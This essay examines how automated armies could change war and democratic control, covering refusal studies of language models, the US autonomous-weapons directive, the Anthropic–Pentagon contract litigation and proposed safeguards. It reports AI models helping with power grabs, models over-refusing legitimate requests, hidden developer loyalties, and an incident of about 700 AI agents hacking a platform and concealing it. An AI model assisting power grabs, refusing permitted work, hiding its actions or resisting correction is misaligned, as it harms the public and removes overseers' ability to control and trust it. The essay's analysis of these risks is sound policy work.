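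Even this modest effect may not come from soldiers' safety. Readers who learn that a government has chosen drones may guess that the enemy is too dangerous for ground troops. If so, the two groups are judging different wars. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) addressed this by leading readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. In three experiments based on Walsh and Schulzke's design, readers supported drone attacks as much as attacks by ground troops. This weakens the case that safer soldiers make war more popular but doesn't refute it, because readers who think the weather determined the choice may also pay less attention to who is in danger.

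In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain why it is hard to tell from real wars whether casualties reduce public support. If a government stays out of a war because it fears a backlash over casualties, there are no casualties to compare with opinion polls. The wars that did happen are also hard to interpret. One study the book cites found that support for the American mission in Somalia had already fallen before the 1993 battle in which 18 American soldiers died, although many people believe those deaths turned the public against it. The same study found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of a Marine barracks there. During the Iraq war, some politicians and civilians argued for a greater effort so that the dead would not have died in vain.

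Several of the scholars Walsh and Schulzke discuss think that leaders exaggerate the public's sensitivity to casualties. If so, robot soldiers could make governments more willing to use force even if voters' views stayed the same, because leaders would stop worrying about a backlash that might never have come.

Autonomy would add little to this effect in the air because, as Walsh and Schulzke point out, drone pilots are already out of danger. The effect could be much larger on the ground, where robots would replace the infantry whose deaths voters are most likely to notice.

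Legislatures might lose influence too. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying military forces and to withdraw them after 60 days if Congress doesn't let them stay. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* argues that the law assumes the forces are human. A president who sent only machines abroad might claim that it didn't apply. Courts could reject that claim, but Congress would also have less reason to object to a war with no American troops in it.

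All these experiments measure a first reaction to a few paragraphs about a war in which nobody has yet died. By the time voters can punish a government for a real war, they have heard months of argument from politicians, paid for the war through taxes or higher prices, and seen pictures of the people it killed. A large effect in a survey might not last until then, and a small one could grow if the war went on for years without any of the country's own soldiers dying.

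### How violence could shift to civilians

The drone story in the 2015 experiment included a promise that no American military personnel would be at risk, but no such promise about civilians. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that taking soldiers off the battlefield would make enemies more likely to attack civilians.

Gartzke starts from the view that governments often fight because they disagree about who would win or who cares more about the outcome. Fighting gives them evidence on both, and a government that keeps fighting after heavy casualties must care a great deal. Losing a thousand robots shows only that a government can afford them. He therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent, because they cost less, but also to last longer and settle less.

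Suppose a rich country sends robots against a guerrilla movement. The guerrillas destroy fifty of them and the country orders fifty more. Nobody at home is grieving, so there is little pressure to stop. In the past the guerrillas could have created that pressure by ambushing a patrol of soldiers. Now they can give up, or they can attack something the country values more than machines, such as its diplomats, tourists or train passengers.

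If both countries have robots, one robot army will eventually destroy the other. But the losing government can still refuse terms and start building replacements. The winner can bomb the factories, and if the loser still holds out, the winner will be tempted to kill people until the loser gives in. Gartzke compares this with the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another war of trenches. They hoped to hit military targets precisely, but their crews usually couldn't, and the two governments ended up bombing cities.

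Bombing is far more accurate now, which weakens the comparison. Gartzke replies that accuracy doesn't help against an enemy who can lose every machine and still refuse to concede. He also accepts that many weaker opponents would concede, and that some disputes would never become wars if everyone could see which side's robots would win. Fewer people might die where machines fought each other far from towns.

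*Blood and robots* is a theoretical argument, and other researchers dispute part of it. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that a state much stronger than its opponent can use autonomous weapons to make credible threats without stationing its own troops in harm's way. If so, losing robots is not always a sign of weak commitment. The article predicts that autonomous weapons will change little between states of roughly equal strength, because a credible threat would still have to put soldiers and civilians at risk.

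If Gartzke is right, voters who support a robot war because they expect no deaths on their own side are mistaken. Bombings at home might turn them against the war, or might make them angrier and more determined to fight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article is closer to the second view, predicting that attacks on American civilians would give a president grounds to continue a robot war indefinitely.

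Gartzke extends the argument to controlling populations. Occupying a country takes many people, and heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control". Ground robots that could patrol streets cheaply might make occupation attractive again, and a government that owned them could also use them against its own citizens. He calls this "highly speculative", and experiments about air strikes on Yemen can't test it.

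### AI models asked to help seize power

Human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people. If robots replaced them, the robots' AI models might also refuse. The closest evidence comes from studies that count how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, refuse written requests.

*PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models with requests for help shifting power from one party to another. The models refused 23.6 per cent of the requests that the study classed as power grabs, and 14.5 and 3.1 per cent of two other kinds of power-shifting request. These figures are for requests in English from a human user of unstated nationality. Models were more reluctant to help take power from a whole society than from a smaller target. This is encouraging because a coup takes power from a whole society, but the models still didn't refuse roughly three-quarters of the power grabs.

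That doesn't measure how often the models would help with a military coup, because a power grab may not involve soldiers. A model that doesn't refuse may still give useless advice.

The differences between models may matter more than the average refusal rate. The most compliant model refused 1.3 per cent of the study's requests, and the most reluctant refused 35.2 per cent. A ruler who could choose between suppliers would have little reason to pick the most reluctant model. Models that refused more power grabs also tended to refuse more of the requests included for comparison. Some of what looks like resistance to tyranny may therefore be general reluctance, which an army would regard as a fault to fix.

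A model might always refuse one request and always help with another, so an average refusal rate of 23.6 per cent doesn't mean that any particular order has about a one-in-four chance of failing. To estimate that chance, the people in the square would need to know which kind of order the ruler was going to give.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses requests closer to those a dictator might make. It adapts 96 of them from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, a test of whether models will assist authoritarian rule. Twelve requests cover each of eight subjects, including military coups, suppression of the opposition, surveillance and ethnic persecution. The study also compares models by where their developers are headquartered, and tests whether models that refuse a request in one language also refuse it in another. A general in Cairo or Beijing will give his orders in Arabic or Chinese,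 so a model that refuses only in English would not protect people there.

A model can also fail people by refusing too much, for example if it won't help a citizen get round a ban on public meetings imposed by a president who has closed parliament. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on requests to evade rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception in the case at hand. Another AI model classified each response as help, outright refusal or deflection, and recorded whether the tested model recognised what was wrong with the rule.

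The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests, even though the requests raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5 per cent of cases, they discussed the reason for not obeying the rule but still declined to help. The models could therefore often discuss whether a rule was legitimate without this changing their response to the request.

The 75.4 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 23.6 per cent in *PowerBench*, because the two studies used different requests and scored them separately. But together they suggest that models often help with power grabs and usually insist on obedience to bad rules. That combination is worrying because it would suit a leader carrying out a self-coup, who would need help while he was breaking the law and would make the rules afterwards.

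In all three studies, a model refuses by writing that it won't help, whereas a conscript refuses by not pulling the trigger. A model that controlled an armed drone might get a map reference and a message that armed men were attacking a government building, and never receive anything that looked like a request to join a coup. Like a soldier steering a robot from another city, it would have to rely on its cameras and what its commander told it. Splitting the work among several models could hide the purpose further, because one could plan a route and another could identify people, with neither given the full plan.

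A more informative experiment would put models in charge of simulated police or army units for several days and mix unlawful orders with ordinary ones. Researchers would count both the unlawful orders each model obeyed and the lawful ones it refused, since no army would keep a machine that often refused lawful orders. They would also have to test the exact version the army used.

Whoever controls a model's training can change its behaviour, and *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) is about removing refusals from models for military use. Armies have ordinary reasons to want this. For example, a bomb-disposal team can't work with a model that refuses any request mentioning explosives. But a public model's good test score would give citizens little evidence of how a copy behaves after a ministry retrains it.

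## Who commands armed AI under present rules and contracts

Whether an army may connect an AI model to a weapon, or retrain the model to stop it refusing orders, depends partly on the army's own rules and partly on its contract with the developer. The United States is a useful example of both because its directive on autonomous weapons is public and a contract dispute over whether an AI supplier could rule out some uses in advance has gone to court. Formally, the president and the officials he appoints have final authority.

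### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. Even Pentagon officials often cite this nonexistent requirement, according to War on the Rocks.

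Most of the directive's requirements are procedural. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers have to review it. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons twice more, once before the weapon enters the acquisition process and again before the forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. All of these officials serve under the president, and neither Congress nor a court has a vote in either review.

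DefenseScoop (2023) lists several kinds of weapons that are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt too. An American military service probably wouldn't need senior approval under the directive to buy guns like those in the West Bank, although other laws would limit their use within the United States.

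The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole because the grounds include "urgent military need", which a government can easily claim in a crisis. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense said this could be because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it or because the department had granted waivers.

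The directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from malfunctioning, attacking the wrong target or falling into the wrong hands. It offers much less protection against a legitimate commander who gives an unlawful order. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

Other major powers have made no firmer promise. China officially supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly, and Russia says existing international law is enough.

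### A contract with two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts it sets out. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic got a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

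Anthropic gave the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the department or its main contractor, it could not see what users asked Claude, change the model or shut it down. If the department had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous drone, that would have broken the contract, but Anthropic might never have found out.

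In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions. Directive 3000.09 would let the department field a fully autonomous weapon once officials had reviewed it, but Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude in one at all.

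Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. A more reliable model might remove that objection. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. For instance, a government can lawfully hold millions of scattered records, but until recently it lacked the staff to combine them into a file on every citizen. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore gives little protection against such surveillance.

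### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were exchanging drafts by email. Lin describes their negotiations as respectful.

Michael had some grounds for concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

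Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's part in defence work. The two threats conflicted, because using the Act would imply that the department needed Claude.

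Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened criminal consequences if the company didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

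OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to OpenAI, the deal allows all lawful purposes but bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this restriction may rule out few uses, and the department could weaken it by changing its policy. OpenAI also described technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If the safeguards work, they offer protection that Anthropic's contract lacked, because Anthropic had relied on a promise it couldn't enforce.

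Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

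| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Conduct it covers | An adversary may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| First ruling | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March | Court refused to suspend it on 8 April |
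| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, the government changed its account of the danger. In a statement dated 17 March, Michael said Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model so that it followed the company's moral views.

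Lin saw no reason to think that Anthropic would do this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it. Many other software companies could also hide something in an update. In her view, Anthropic stood out because it had questioned the department and explained its refusal in public. The 2010 law covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, and Lin held that open bargaining over a contract did not qualify.

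She also found that the government had broken the law by punishing Anthropic for its speech, which violated the First Amendment, and by denying it a fair chance to respond. Hegseth had announced the result before his officials produced the evidence. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead.

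Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The decision protects a company from punishment for its views but does not entitle it to supply an army on its own terms.

The D.C. Circuit in Washington had been more cautious from the start. In April it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and left the designation in place for the time being, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it in June, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

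On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the government, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin's ruling concerned the other law, so it did not protect Anthropic here.

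### Why the majority saw a developer's influence as a risk

The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law concerned hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier counted as a risk only if it meant harm. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for any motive, and "deny" to mean declining to grant. On that reading, a supplier that controls what its model may do, and withholds some uses from the military, can fit the definition even if it acts openly and in good faith. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes a line saying that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

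The military concern behind this is serious. An army can test shells by firing a sample, but it can't test a model on every order it might one day give, and the developer's training choices affect how the model responds to all of them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suggested bad intent. But the same kind of refusal during a battle could get soldiers killed, even if the developer meant well.

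The majority also thought judges should defer more to the department on national security. If a court waited for proof of sabotage, the proof might not come until a weapon had failed.

Henderson replied that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who used deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

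Her objection seems strong on the facts Lin set out. All developers influence their models, including the models the Pentagon bought instead, so influence alone can't explain why only Anthropic was too risky to use. Anthropic differed by insisting on two limits. If that is enough for a security finding, the department can turn an ordinary disagreement over terms into one.

The reasoning could also reach beyond contracts. If a developer trained a model to refuse to fire on unarmed crowds, it would also be controlling what the model does and withholding a use from the military. A secretary who found the refusal unreasonable might be able to exclude the developer without showing that it meant harm. No court has decided such a case, and firing on an unarmed crowd would usually be illegal anyway. But a developer that wanted military contracts would now have a reason to leave the refusal out.

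The penalty also gives other suppliers a reason to be careful. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the measures. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies warned the court that such punishment would discourage experts from speaking about dangerous uses of AI.

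On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

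### If the government breaks the law

The lawsuits can settle what this government may do to this supplier, but not who ought to control armed AI. A hard case for any answer to that question is a government that itself breaks the law. Suppose a president has lost an election and has ten weeks left in office. He orders an AI system to search phone and camera records for people organising protests against him, and sends police robots to detain them. His lawyers call this a lawful response to an emergency.

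Hegseth says the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide how the armed forces use AI, not "unelected tech executives". This is a good democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, the army's powers would depend on which company had won which contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

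The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if AI becomes as important as its developers say, no government will let a private company keep independent control of it, whatever the law allows. He has said that he was describing how states behave, not praising it. His prediction is plausible, and Hegseth's ultimatum fits it well.

But in the example, the president's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. An "all lawful uses" term would forbid the arrests on paper, but somebody would still have to stop them in time. As a rough guide to how long that takes, in the Anthropic case Lin blocked the government's measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and her final ruling came after exactly six months. The president in the example could have his opponents in custody long before then.

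Supporters of the Pentagon's view can fairly reply that the courts worked, since the government complied with Lin's first order for more than five months. But that order was easy to obey because it only required the government to hold off on cutting ties with a supplier. A president who expected to lose power might find it much harder to accept an order to release his opponents.

Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claims only the right to decline uses that he thinks the technology can't perform safely or that would undermine democracy. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, has also defended a supplier's right to say no. Declining to sell something is a much smaller power than commanding an army, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The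 developer may also know best where its model fails, and it can refuse a use on those grounds without claiming authority over military decisions.

Anthropic's contract would have done less to restrain the president in the example than either side's rhetoric suggested. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the company couldn't see the searches or stop them. A president willing to defy the constitution would hardly be deterred by terms of service. Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hidden access to the deployed model helped clear the company of being a security threat, but it also means the company could not have stopped the model in an emergency.

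A supplier's refusal does more good if it comes before the developer has adapted its model for mass surveillance. The president then has to find another company to do it, which takes time and may alert people. This protection weakens as more companies become able to do the work. OpenAI, for example, made its deal within hours.

The supplier may also abuse its position. A company that can forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance can forbid other uses too, and its leaders may not have good values or keep them. One company might withhold its model from a government it had campaigned against. Another might sell an unrestricted model to a ruler but keep some control through a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought worries about.

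The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a bleaker conclusion in his March 2026 essay *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*. He expects AI to eventually staff the army and police, along with most of the rest of the economy. Neither the government nor the AI company could then safely have sole control. If the machines obey every order the government calls lawful, the president gets an obedient police force. If they obey the company, its unelected executives gain power over the state.

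Patel's argument is the most relevant to an automated force because it doesn't depend on people still being there to refuse. The other two positions implicitly depend on human staff. A court order takes effect because officers carry it out, and a company's limits matter most when employees or officials report that somebody has broken them. If machines replaced those people, a legal victory for either Anthropic or the Pentagon would settle which of them controlled the machines, but the public could still have no check on the winner.

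His title also refers to the dispute's timing. In 2026 the government could drop Claude and lose a useful tool, and Anthropic could refuse and lose some customers. If the same dispute arose over the model that ran the country's police, neither side could accept the consequences of pulling out.

### The price of private expertise

Governments buy AI from private companies because they can't easily build equally good models themselves. Political scientists call the general problem the governor's dilemma. A ruler who relies on someone more competent gets better results but loses some control, and keeping full control may mean accepting worse help.

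The Pentagon faced this choice over Claude. Hegseth admired what the model could do, while Michael complained that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government tried to resolve the problem by threatening Anthropic, but it still wanted the company's expertise. Trump's order to cut Anthropic off also required it to keep helping for months. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

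A government could regain some control by buying from several developers, so that no single refusal stopped its work. Each supplier would then be easier to replace, which would weaken each supplier's limits. The government could also train its own models, but it would have to hire scarce engineers and might end up with a worse weapon than its rivals have. Or it could test every model thoroughly before use, as the department already does to some extent. Testing reveals many unwanted refusals, but officials who find one still need someone who can retrain the model.

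As a government gains more control over autonomous weapons, outside engineers can do less to limit that control. An army of human soldiers divides knowledge and authority among thousands of people. When the knowledge behind autonomous weapons belongs to one company, the army depends on that company. If the government acquires the knowledge, it ends that dependence but also removes one of the few remaining groups outside the state that could object.

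Suppliers may want to keep some influence. On a call with Tesla investors in October 2025, Elon Musk said he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had at least "a strong influence" over it, which he distinguished from outright control. He was referring to Tesla's humanoid robots, which the company intends for factories and homes. He wanted a larger share of the votes so that other shareholders couldn't remove him after he had built the robots.

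The remark was about corporate control and isn't evidence of a plan to seize power. But a country might call up civilian robots in a war, and who controlled their software updates could then matter a great deal. If the Pentagon bought such robots and Tesla tried to restrict their use, the appeals court's reasoning could apply to Tesla too. The secretary of war would decide whether to invoke it.

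## Proposed safeguards for automated armies

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Several commanders had refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. An automated force might have no such commanders. Preserving this safeguard would require designing the machines to refuse such orders, or keeping enough people in the chain of command who could refuse them.

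### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Human soldiers have a duty to reject illegal orders. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that machines should have to do the same if they take over soldiers' work. He added that this requirement would be useless if somebody could illegally reprogram the machines first. So the machines would also have to prevent illegal changes to themselves.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a legal proposal. They want AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but won't break the law for them. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its boss an "AI henchman". The proposal mostly concerns software that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. Such tasks could include steering military drones and giving orders to soldiers or police.

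The law restrains officials partly through fear of punishment, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, worry mainly that this fear would not restrain AI henchmen. An official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit, but an AI henchman would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. They use an example from a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders Seal Team Six commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, whereas AI henchmen might carry out the order.

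The same gap could appear outside a coup. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight never recovers. The prisoner can sue a human warden. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if the warden were an AI, there might be nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person and the state may be immune. They propose giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights, and keeping any agent that doesn't reliably follow the law out of sensitive government work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this extends the old principle in agency law that a person acting for somebody else must still obey the law.

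Current models can read laws as written and look up court decisions, so programmers don't have to translate each law into computer code, as lawyers used to assume they would. Such translation is hopeless for a phrase like "unreasonable search". Getting models to obey the law is a separate problem, and the refusal tests described earlier are not reassuring. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a method Congress has specified, that the agents follow the law.

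Many laws are also poorly suited to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it far faster or at far greater scale. The lawful mass surveillance that Amodei feared is one example.

The law is often unclear. A machine that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach a conclusion that no judge would accept, and then act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to have the machine predict how a court would rule, so that humans keep the final say. But many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court. The prediction would also have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. And a single judge who could change how every machine interpreted the law would be extremely powerful, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen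 at random from around the country.

Requiring machines to follow the law gives less protection against a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts, because he can make his orders legal. If he bans public meetings and the judges uphold the ban, the machines will break up the meetings, whereas a conscript with a cousin in the crowd might refuse. The machines could put some laws first, such as the constitution and the law against murder, which are harder to change than an ordinary statute. That would help against a president who suddenly tried to close parliament, but much less against one who spent ten years rewriting the constitution.

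American presidents have a further advantage, because they can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could still require machines to reject a president's interpretation in some cases, but they expect a constitutional challenge. Scholars have only begun to work on such questions. More than forty of them met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

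### Machines that always yield

Other people think the greater danger is a machine that doesn't stop when told to. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The code requires a model never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027.

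Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the matter was urgent because of an incident that July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft wrote the code for its models in general, not for weapons, but the principle matters even more for armed machines. A tank that misreads the law and resists correction may be impossible to stop without destroying it, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake may refuse to write a letter.

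Shulman's condition that machines prevent illegal reprogramming conflicts with Microsoft's code, which forbids them to resist correction. A machine may be unable to tell illegal reprogramming from legitimate correction, since in both cases an engineer with a valid password installs new software. Making mistakes easy to correct also makes it easy for a plotter to remove the machine's refusals.

But a rule that machines must yield to human control doesn't specify which human, so it protects people from the machines but not from whoever commands them. Wiblin pointed out to Shulman that the situation would be extremely unstable if all of an army's equipment followed the same general's instructions.

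A robot soldier may be able to refuse illegal orders without having to resist engineers, if safeguards outside the machine protect its software from tampering. The machine would accept shutdown from any authorised person, and would refuse an illegal order by not acting on it. Changing its software would require the consent of several institutions. Forethought's 2025 report on coups suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people can check whether anybody has tampered with the model. A ruler could still switch the whole army off, but that is usually less dangerous than being able to order it to attack a crowd.

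### A president, a legislature and one army

In Latin America, presidents and congresses have often opposed each other, with the supreme court divided, until the army picked a side. Shulman expects automated forces to face the same kind of crisis.

Suppose a legislature of 180 members meets at eight in the evening to remove a president who has ignored an election result. The president has declared an emergency and says it suspends the legislature. Ninety-one members vote to remove him, one of them by telephone. The president says the telephone vote doesn't count, which would leave the legislature one vote short of a majority. The speaker, who becomes acting president if the vote is valid, orders the army's machines to protect the building. The president orders them to clear it. The supreme court can't meet until morning. The 400 armed machines in the capital all run the same model.

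Machines that always obey their commander will probably clear the building, because the president still has the command codes. The designers connected the machines to the commander-in-chief without anyone deciding that a president should win such a dispute.

Law-following machines would have to decide whether a telephone vote counts. If they relied on their own reading of the law, software would choose the head of state, and because all 400 would be copies of one model, there would be no independent officer to disagree. If they tried to predict the court's ruling, they might give the speaker a 55 per cent chance of winning, which would be a poor basis for either arresting the president or obeying him.

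The machines could stand by until a court can rule in the morning. But if the president also has 200 loyal human guards, the guards can clear the building overnight, and there may be no legislature left by the time the court rules.

A narrow rule, agreed long before the crisis, would probably work better than any of these. While two authorities disputed command, the machines could hold fire on an order from either but use force only on orders from both. The machines that guard parliament would need an exception, because otherwise the president could order them to stand aside for his 200 men. Those machines might keep all armed outsiders away until the court ruled, and only the legislature could call them off.

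This rule favours the legislature, which in this example only has to remain in place. In another crisis, the legislature might be breaking the law. Politicians are more likely to accept that risk when they don't know which side they will be on. Shulman wants rival parties to use AI to help find such cases, explore them together in advance, and then approve the machines' principles by a large supermajority. He also suggests very rapid judicial review, which might help more here than more intelligent machines if a court could meet within an hour.

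The law sometimes gives law-following machines a clear rule to follow. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks for it, so the rule would have been clear once the Assembly had voted in December 2024. The danger came before the vote, when troops might have prevented it. If President Yoon had already controlled the Assembly, there would have been no vote and no rival authority for the machines to obey.

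### Dividing control

After the Second World War, American scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb supported the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian control. For a few years a civilian commission kept the bombs, so the armed forces couldn't use them without its cooperation. As the Cold War intensified, presidents transferred most of the bombs to the military. Dividing control of a weapon is possible, but hard to sustain when people fear an enemy.

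Forethought recommends that armies develop military AI with several independent suppliers, and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. Forethought's policy ideas also include software that confines a weapon to a set area and a requirement for authorisation by more than one person. These are meant especially to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents.

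To illustrate the effect of requiring extra approvals, suppose each official independently approves an unlawful order with probability 0.4 and a lawful one with probability 0.95. These figures are invented.

| Approval needed | Unlawful order goes ahead | Lawful order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 40 times in 100 | 95 times in 100 |
| Any two of three officials | 35 times in 100 | 99 times in 100 |
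| All three officials | 6 times in 100 | 86 times in 100 |

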